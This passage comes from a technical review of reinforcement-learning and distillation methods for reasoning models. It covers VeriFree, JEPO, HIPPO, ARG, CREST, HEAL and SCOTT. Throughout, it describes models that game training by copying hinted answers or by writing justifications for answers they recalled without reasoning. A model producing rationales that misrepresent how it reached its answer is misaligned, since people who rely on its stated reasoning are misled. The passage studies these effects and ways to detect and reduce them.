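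Expressing less doubt can also be harmless. In chemistry, SDPO quickly improved accuracy while making responses much shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how many kinds of task the training covers. Short, confident reasoning works when the test questions resemble the training questions, but mathematics tests often require an approach the model wasn't trained on, and then it needs to detect its own mistakes.

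### Rewards based on the probability of the answer

Many questions have known answers that are hard for a program to check, because a correct answer can take many forms. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, a method that avoids this check. The model reads the question $x$ and writes a rationale $r$. A program then appends the reference answer $y$ and computes the probability that the model would give it, $p(y\mid x,r)$, which is used as the reward.

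If only one answer string is correct, the expected reward is the same as with an ordinary check. For a given rationale, the chance that a sampled answer $a$ passes is

$$\sum_a p(a\mid x,r)\,\mathbf 1[a=y]=p(y\mid x,r)$$

A rationale that leads to the reference answer 80% of the time earns 0.8 every time, instead of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. This makes training less noisy without changing what it favours on average. The gradient has one part for the rationale and one for the answer:

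$$\mathbb E_r\Big[p(y\mid x,r)\,\big(\nabla\log p(r\mid x)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x,r)\big)\Big]$$

JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, uses the logarithm of the same probability. Like TRICE, it aims to raise $\log p(y\mid x)$, but it does so through a lower bound:

$$\log \mathbb E_r\,p(y\mid x,r)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_r\log p(y\mid x,r)$$

The gradient of the bound is

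$$\mathbb E_r\Big[\log p(y\mid x,r)\,\nabla\log p(r\mid x)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x,r)\Big]$$

The second term now has a fixed weight of 1, so training makes the reference answer more likely after every rationale, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rationale that ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.02 after this rationale, VeriFree trains the answer with a weight of 0.02 and JEPO with a weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the fixed weight teaches the model to ignore its rationale, much as hint short-cutting does.

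A version of JEPO that averages over several rationales reduces the problem. It weights each rationale's answer term by that rationale's share of the total probability. If the flawed rationale gives "6" a probability of 0.02 and a second gives it 0.78, the flawed one gets a weight of 0.02/0.80, or 2.5%. If all the rationales are equally bad, they still get equal weight.

Under both methods, the model never sees the answer while writing, so it can't copy the answer from the prompt. It can still write "It must be the grocery cart" and then repeat that as its final answer. This counts as answer copying because nothing supports the early statement. Unlike a hint, the statement is often wrong, and the reward is then low.

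The two rewards score such guesses differently. For example, on a question with five options, a vague rationale might leave each option with a probability of 0.2, while one that argues for a random option gives that option 0.96 and the others 0.01 each.

| Rationale | Average VeriFree reward | Average JEPO reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Commits to a random option | 0.20 | −3.69 |
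| Always leads to the correct option | 0.96 | −0.04 |

VeriFree gives vague reasoning and a random guess the same reward on average, as an ordinary answer check would. JEPO penalises the guess heavily because the logarithm of a small probability is very negative. Neither reward favours blind guessing over sound reasoning, but both would highly reward a shortcut that is usually right.

There seems to be no published test of how early the answer appears under either reward. The available results show no obvious collapse into guessing. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 33.3% to 46.9%, almost the same score as training with a separate model to check answers, and its responses became about 39% longer. But longer responses are only weak evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ordinary final-answer rewards often made rationales less important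 to the answer, and VeriFree has the same expected objective when there is one correct string.

### Answers remembered from earlier training

A guess is most likely to be right if the model has seen the problem before. Collections of hard problems are scarce, so the problems used in reinforcement learning often also appear in a model's earlier training data. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) studied what happens when the model remembers the answers but hasn't learned how to solve the problems.

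They created this situation on purpose. They took questions from DeepScaleR, a mathematics collection, and MedQA, a medical one, and removed those that the original model could answer more than half the time. This left about 5,000 questions in each field. They then fine-tuned models mostly on the answers alone, but included rationales for 20% of the data so that the models didn't lose the ability to reason. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on the same questions.

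The first of two probes for early retrieval, the logit lens, translates a model's internal activity at each layer into probabilities over words. After reinforcement learning, the correct answer became much more prominent in the early layers and stayed prominent throughout the writing of the rationale. The model therefore seems to have had the answer available before it worked through the problem.

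The second probe compares two orders of writing. Let $K$ be the negative log-probability that the model assigns to a text, so that a text it finds natural has a low $K$. With $r$ for the rationale and $y$ for the answer, the gap is

$$\Delta=\big[K(y)+K(r\mid y)\big]-\big[K(r)+K(y\mid r)\big]$$

A positive gap means that the model assigns the two texts a higher probability when the rationale comes first. The gap would be zero for a perfectly consistent model, since both sums measure the probability of the same pair of texts, but real models assign different probabilities to the two orders.

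| Training stage of Qwen2.5-7B | Gap on overlapping problems | Gap on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 14.84 | 13.72 |
| After fine-tuning | 6.08 | 6.92 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 4.28 |

Lin and colleagues read the fall to 0.93 as a sign that about half of the rationales on overlapping problems had become justifications for an answer the model already had. An average can't show this, because every problem could have a gap near zero. The gap also fell on MATH-500, and most of the fall on both sets came from fine-tuning. The two sets differed during reinforcement learning, when the gap fell a further 5 points or so on the overlapping problems but under 3 on MATH-500.

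Even that drop could come from answers the model remembered from before reinforcement learning or from its practice during reinforcement learning, which included the overlapping problems but not MATH-500. A comparison with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers the model had never seen would separate the two effects.

The text also got worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a judge, preferred the fine-tuned model's rationales for MedQA training questions to those written after reinforcement learning, although it compared only responses with correct answers.

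### Generalisation and the proposed remedy

Lin and colleagues' remedy, HIPPO, uses hints to produce samples of copying for comparison. Whenever the model solves a problem without a hint, it also writes several responses with the correct answer in its prompt. A small language model compares the unhinted rationale with each hinted one, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. If the unhinted rationale wins more than half of these comparisons, it earns a bonus on top of the usual reward for a correct answer. The model never trains on the hinted responses as examples.

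The mathematical argument starts from the aim of moving the model's distribution of rationales, $p$, away from that of a model that relies on shortcuts, $q$. Rewarding the divergence between them directly would be unstable, because it has no upper limit. A standard inequality gives a bounded substitute. Let $W$ be the average rate at which rationales from $p$ beat rationales from $q$. Two rationales from $q$ would each win half the time, and so

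$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\ \ge\ 2\left(W-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

A win rate of 80%, for example, means the divergence is at least 0.18 nats. HIPPO uses the hinted responses as samples from $q$, which assumes that a model reading an answer behaves like one remembering it.

Comparing rationales with hinted ones makes the judge's task easier. When Qwen2.5-7B assessed single rationales, it was right only 53.9% of the time, close to guessing. When it ranked eight rationales this way, its top choice was good 86.9% of the time.

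The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three rows come from models trained on mathematics, and the last three from models trained on medicine.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After HIPPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR | 38.8 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| TheoremQA, questions that apply theorems | 39.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, subjects other than mathematics | 53.0 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
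| MedQA | 49.5 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| MedMCQA, another set of medical questions | 48.4 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| GPQA, genetics | 26.6 | 25.0 | 32.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved scores on every test except genetics, even in subjects the model hadn't been trained on. Any harm from remembered answers was therefore smaller than the benefit of the training. HIPPO's scores were higher still, by an average of 1.5 points on the mathematics and general tests and 2.4 points on the medical and biology tests.

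The gains are consistent with HIPPO discouraging copying, but they don't confirm it. The judge rewards whichever rationale looks better, and rationales written from hints tend to have several faults at once. A model could recall the answer first and still be rewarded for writing a more careful justification. Repeating the two probes on a model trained with HIPPO would show whether the answer still appears so early.

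## Ways to keep copying out of the training data

A model can't copy a hint it never received, so the simplest remedy is to leave the answer out of the prompt and sample more attempts at the problems the model failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 57% for a problem the model solves one time in ten and 8% for one it solves one time in a hundred. Zhang and colleagues compare HEAL with a baseline that makes 30 attempts at an ordinary problem and 260 at a hard one, where at most one of the first 30 succeeded. With 260 attempts, the chance is 93% for a problem the model solves one time in a hundred, but only 23% for one it solves one time in a thousand. If the model can't solve a problem at all, more sampling doesn't help, and the problem drops out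 of the training set.

The problems missing from the training set are the hardest ones, so the set leans towards what the model can already do. More sampling also adds more lucky guesses, though rarely when the answers are numbers. A compromise is to use the hint only at first. TRICE, for example, starts with a hinted rationale and replaces it with the first correct one the model produces without the hint.

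### Starting from part of a reference solution

When a problem comes with a complete worked solution, a program can show the model only the beginning and let it write the rest, so the model usually has no answer to copy. In *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use a method of this kind, Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG), inside GRPO for problems on which every attempt fails.

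1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem. If all of them fail, the program computes how improbable the model finds each part of the reference solution.
2. The program picks one of a few guidance levels at random, which sets how much of the solution to reveal. One level reveals nothing.
3. The model continues from the revealed part, called the prefix. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has eight continuations.
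4. Correct continuations replace some of the failed attempts, with those written without a prefix taking priority. If none is correct, the reference solution goes in instead.
5. The model trains on the whole text, including the prefix, as a response to the plain question.

A longer prefix makes success more likely but leaves the model less to write for itself. Wang and colleagues measure this trade-off by how far the training texts are from the model's own correct solutions, which are the posterior over rationales discussed earlier. Let $r$ be the reference solution, $\pi(r)$ the probability that the model would write it unaided, and $p$ the model's chance of solving the problem. For a prefix of $t$ tokens, let $d_t$ be the chance of a correct continuation that differs from the reference, and $S_t$ the negative log-probability of the rest of the reference. For a single continuation, with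 the reference as the fallback, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log\frac{p}{\pi(r)}-d_tS_t+(1-d_t)\log(1-d_t)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the prefix, and the last always lies between −0.37 and 0, so the best prefix is roughly the one with the largest $d_tS_t$. Suppose the whole reference has a negative log-probability of 100 nats. A long prefix that leaves 25 nats and succeeds 44% of the time has a $d_tS_t$ of 11. A shorter one that leaves 50 nats and succeeds 24% of the time has a $d_tS_t$ of 12, so it is slightly better even though it fails more often.

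Estimating $d_t$ for every prefix of every problem would take too many samples. ARG instead learns one set of probabilities for the guidance levels, shared by all problems, from the continuations it generates anyway. In the Qwen3-8B run, the probabilities shifted towards shorter prefixes as training went on.

The table compares three ways of handling problems on which all eight attempts failed. The model is Qwen3-4B, the tests are five sets of competition problems, and the figures are percentages.

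| Replacement for failed attempts | Solved at least once in 12 attempts | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference solution | 56.7 | 28.4 |
| Correct solutions from eight more unaided attempts | 60.0 | 34.0 |
| ARG | 67.3 | 41.1 |

During training, ARG found a usable continuation for 66.0% of the failed problems, compared with 32.5% for unaided resampling. The two rates weren't measured on exactly the same problems, because each run had its own set of failures.

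The first column needs some caution. Of the 150 problems in the five tests, ARG solved 101 and resampling solved 90. Ordinary GRPO solved 96 without any extra attempts, so resampling apparently lowered the score, which is hard to explain except as noise. The seven-point gap in average accuracy is better evidence for prefixes. ARG also beat SAGE, a method that turns the reference into hints, by 101 problems to 94 with Qwen3-4B and by 105 to 99 with Qwen3-8B.

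The method's main limitation is that it needs full solutions, which many datasets lack. Wang and colleagues tested it only within GRPO, on mathematics, with Qwen3 models. A prefix can also end just before the answer, or contain it if the reference solution states it early. The model can then finish by copying, although the factor $S_t$ makes the program less likely to choose prefixes that leave little to write.

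### Changing what the prompt asks for

Often only the final answer is available. Lee and colleagues tested whether including it in the prompt harms the training data. They kept the answer in the prompt and varied only the instruction. The table gives Qwen3-8B's percent accuracy on MATH-500 after training on the resulting rationales. The losses are in percentage points and don't always exactly match the differences between the rounded scores.

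| Instruction | Accuracy | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No answer shown | 95.1 | |
| Argue towards the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive first | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Final check | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Out of band | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Lee and colleagues used the "Argue towards the answer" prompt in their main experiment. The derive-first prompt, which has the model work from scratch and state the answer only at the end, removes nearly three quarters of the loss, somewhat more than the "two-thirds" they claim.

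They describe the other two instructions as neutral but don't define them in the paper. Going by the names, "final check" lets the model use the answer to check a finished solution. "Out of band" presumably supplies the answer separately from the task, as information the model doesn't have to use. For a problem whose answer is 20, the difference would be between "show why the answer is 20", "solve this, then compare your result with 20" and a separate note that lists 20 as the reference answer.

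Although the exact wording is unclear, most of the harm clearly comes from asking the model to justify a known answer, and much less comes from the answer being visible. The smallest losses are less certain because Lee and colleagues trained the two neutral versions with a slightly different memory-saving setup. An answer-blind model trained with that setup scored 96.2% in a single run. Compared with that score, the losses are 2.5 and 1.9 points.

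A bigger limitation is that the experiment used problems Qwen3-8B could solve without help. On such problems, a model given a neutral instruction can ignore the answer and solve the problem itself, so the developer gains nothing from showing the answer. On a problem the model can't solve, its derivation will usually disagree with the answer, and it then has to find the mistake or force the result to fit. The comparison doesn't show which it does. A neutral instruction may also fail when the prompt contains more than the answer. Kim and colleagues asked the model to solve the problem correctly, but this didn't prevent harm when the model saw a full solution.

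### Filtering out suspicious rationales

A developer can also let the model see the answer and then discard rationales that look copied. Lee and colleagues' results support one simple version, which drops rationales that state the answer early or deletes the line where the answer first appears. In the few subjects where a theorem prover can certify the steps, the filter can check the reasoning itself.

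In SkillFactory, Sprague and colleagues use a simpler filter that drops every response containing the word "hint". But they also instruct the model not to mention the hint, so the better it follows instructions, the fewer responses the filter removes.

In the paper's own example, a line through one focus of the ellipse $x^2/25+y^2/9=1$ meets the curve at $P$ and $Q$, and the task is to find the perimeter of the triangle formed by $P$, $Q$ and the other focus. The hint is 20. A proper solution notes that the distances from any point on this ellipse to the two foci add up to 10, so the distances for $P$ and $Q$ total 20. A copied solution might just state that "for an ellipse of this size, the perimeter is 20". Both pass because neither contains the forbidden word. A sound solution that remarks that the symmetry "hints at" a shortcut could fail, depending on how the program matches words.

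The hints can also be wrong, because Sprague and colleagues took them from the final answers of another model, QwQ. If the model writes reasoning that leads to a wrong hint, the answer check accepts it. With 1,000 training examples, SkillFactory averaged 42.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 38.0% for reinforcement learning alone. That comparison doesn't measure the filter's contribution separately, because SkillFactory also teaches the model to check its work and try again.

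### Follow-up questions about each option

A filter can test whether a rationale supports its answer. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) introduces a method called CREST that does this for multiple-choice questions. The model writes 16 rationales per question without hints. For each rationale, it then answers one follow-up question per option about whether that option is correct. With $F$ options and a tolerance of $t$, the program keeps a rationale if it leads to the right answer on the original question and on at least $F-t$ of the follow-up questions.

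The table compares this filter with the ordinary answer filter. All figures are accuracies in percent. ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, answer filter | Llama 3 8B, CREST filter | Gemma 7B, answer filter | Gemma 7B, CREST filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReClor | 64.4 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.7 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.5 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

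The filter raised all six scores slightly, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, even though it left less training data. On CommonsenseQA with Llama 3, a tolerance of 2 worked best, but even the strictest setting, which kept only 42% of the generated rationales, gave better results than the answer filter. In a second stage, CREST trains the model to prefer rationales that lead to more correct answers on follow-up questions, and this raised all six scores further.

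CREST's test is better at catching hint short-cutting than bare assertion. For example, STaR's rationale about Billy describes an airport but then answers "train station". Someone relying on that text would accept the airport and reject the train station, getting two of the five follow-up questions wrong. A strict filter would remove the rationale. With a tolerance of 2, however, three correct answers are enough, so it could pass if the model still gave the official answer to the original question. The data are consistent with this: for about 60% of the CommonsenseQA rationales that led to a wrong answer, the model got exactly three follow-up questions right.

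CREST would give a perfect score to the rationale "It must be the grocery cart", which gives no reason but leads the model to accept the cart and reject the other four options. CREST checks whether the rationale and the answer agree, so a copied rationale can easily pass. It also needs a list of options, and Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak leave mathematics and open-ended questions to future work.

### Looking for sudden jumps to the answer

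HEAL combines a more careful way of giving hints with a filter for copied steps. After the teacher model fails a problem, HEAL searches the first third of the attempt for the step where average entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, rises most. It goes back one step, inserts the hint and lets the teacher continue. The teacher wrote the earlier text without the answer, so the rationale can't open with the answer. But if the rise comes very early, this protects only a few lines.

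The filter then uses a different measure, applied both to these repaired rationales and to those written with the answer in view from the start. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the correct answer and $s_t$ for step $t$, the suspicion ratio is

$$R_t=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})}{\mathrm{NLL}(y\mid x,s_{\le t})+\epsilon}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is high if the model assigns the wording a low probability. The denominator is the negative log-probability of the correct answer after that step, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. A step is suspicious if it is improbable yet makes the correct answer almost certain.

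Suppose an ordinary step has a perplexity of 2 and leaves the answer with a probability of 5%, which gives a ratio of 2/3.0, or about 0.7. A step that abruptly states the answer might have a perplexity of 20 and raise the answer's probability to 90%, which gives a ratio of 20/0.105, or about 190. The program ignores the last two steps, where a sound rationale also states the answer, and uses the highest ratio among the remaining steps as the rationale's score. It then discards the rationales with the highest scores, for example the top 20%.

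Removing a fixed 20% of the hinted rationales is a crude rule. If 50 out of 100 are copied, even a perfect ranking leaves 30 copied ones in the training data. If only five are copied, the filter removes at least 15 good ones. A clever insight can also produce a peak in the ratio because, like a copied answer, it is surprising and settles the question. If the model moves towards the hinted answer in small, natural-sounding steps, there is no peak and the copied rationale passes the filter.

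Zhang and colleagues report that HEAL outperforms ordinary distillation. The full method also adds solutions to hard problems and trains the student in three stages, from unaided rationales to repaired ones, so that result alone doesn't show how well the filter detects copying.

### Training the model to follow its rationale

The remedies so far change which rationales enter the training set. *SCOTT*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), adds examples that make it harder for the model to ignore the rationales. A large teacher model, given the correct answer, writes rationales for training a smaller student. It also writes a rationale for a randomly chosen wrong answer, and the student is trained to give that wrong answer when it receives this rationale.

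For the grapes question, the teacher might write a rationale saying that shoppers buy grapes at a fruit market. The student then trains to answer "fruit market" after this rationale and "grocery cart" after a rationale for the cart. Because the question is the same, the student has to use the rationale to choose the answer. For the wrong-answer (counterfactual) examples, the training loss covers only the answer, so the student doesn't learn to write misleading rationales. A keyword at the start of each example marks it as factual or counterfactual.

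The experiments used the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX as the teacher and the 3-billion-parameter T5 as the student. On four question sets, the counterfactual examples made the student's rationales more useful for predicting its answers, while accuracy stayed about the same. The student's answers also changed more when the researchers randomly replaced half the words in its rationale. By contrast, a student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1% on CommonsenseQA in this test, so its answers depended little on its rationales.

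This addresses hint short-cutting directly, because the student learns that its answer has to match its text. It does little against an early unsupported answer, because "The answer is fruit market" followed by "fruit market" is a perfect counterfactual example. Naming the answer would also raise the score for predicting answers, which, as described in the paper, is the plain gain in a simulator's accuracy, without separate averages for rationales that leak the answer.

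SCOTT also changes how the teacher chooses its words. Besides a token's probability with the correct answer $y$ in the prompt, it adds a bonus

$$G=\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid y)}{P(\text{token}\mid y')}$$

where $y'$ is a wrong answer or an empty string. This favours words that fit only the correct answer and discourages generic remarks. Annotators judged that 63% of the rationales chosen with wrong answers for comparison supported their conclusion, compared with 48% of those chosen by ordinary greedy decoding.

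However, the words whose probability rises most when the model is given the answer include the answer itself. In the earlier example, "grocery cart" had a probability of 0.9 with the hint and 0.02 without it, so its bonus is 3.8 nats, whereas the importance weight would shrink the rationale's influence to about 2%. The bonus may therefore produce more early answers as well as more relevant explanations. Wang and colleagues' experiments used short rationales, where an early answer replaces little reasoning, so the method would need to be tested again on long ones.

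### A choice for 1,000 problems

Suppose a developer has 1,000 mathematics problems with numeric answers, and the model solves 600 of them within eight attempts each. The options differ in what happens to the other 400. The counts in the table are only rough, because the success rates of ARG and resampling come from Qwen3-4B and the share of early answers comes from Lee and colleagues' hinted rationales.

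| Treatment of the 400 failed problems | Rationales gained | Total | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 0 | 600 | No practice on the hardest problems |
| Eight more unaided attempts | 130 | 730 | Extra compute, with 270 problems still missing |
| Continue from reference prefixes | 264 | 864 | Needs full solutions and trains on some of their text |
| Give the answer and ask for an argument | up to 400 | up to 1,000 | The model learns to answer early |
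| Same, but drop early answers | up to 210 | up to 810 | Late copying remains |
| Give the answer as a final check | up to 400 | up to 1,000 | Untested on problems the model can't solve |

The fourth option keeps the most problems but is the hardest to recommend for a strong model. It would make 40% of the training set answer-conditioned, close to the 45.8% that lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.0 points, so leaving out the failed problems would probably be better.

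A sensible order is to keep the 600, resample the 400, and then, if worked solutions exist, use prefixes for what remains. If the developer has only final answers, the safe choice is to stop at about 730 problems.

Hints are easier to justify if the model is weak and its rationales are short, as in STaR. Even then, it is better to resample first and give the answer only for the 270 problems still unsolved. Hinted rationales would then make up at most 27% of the training set. At almost the same share, rationales written to argue towards the answer lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score by 1.5 points. A neutral instruction might lower it less, but the developer would have to train a second copy on the 730 unaided rationales to find out.
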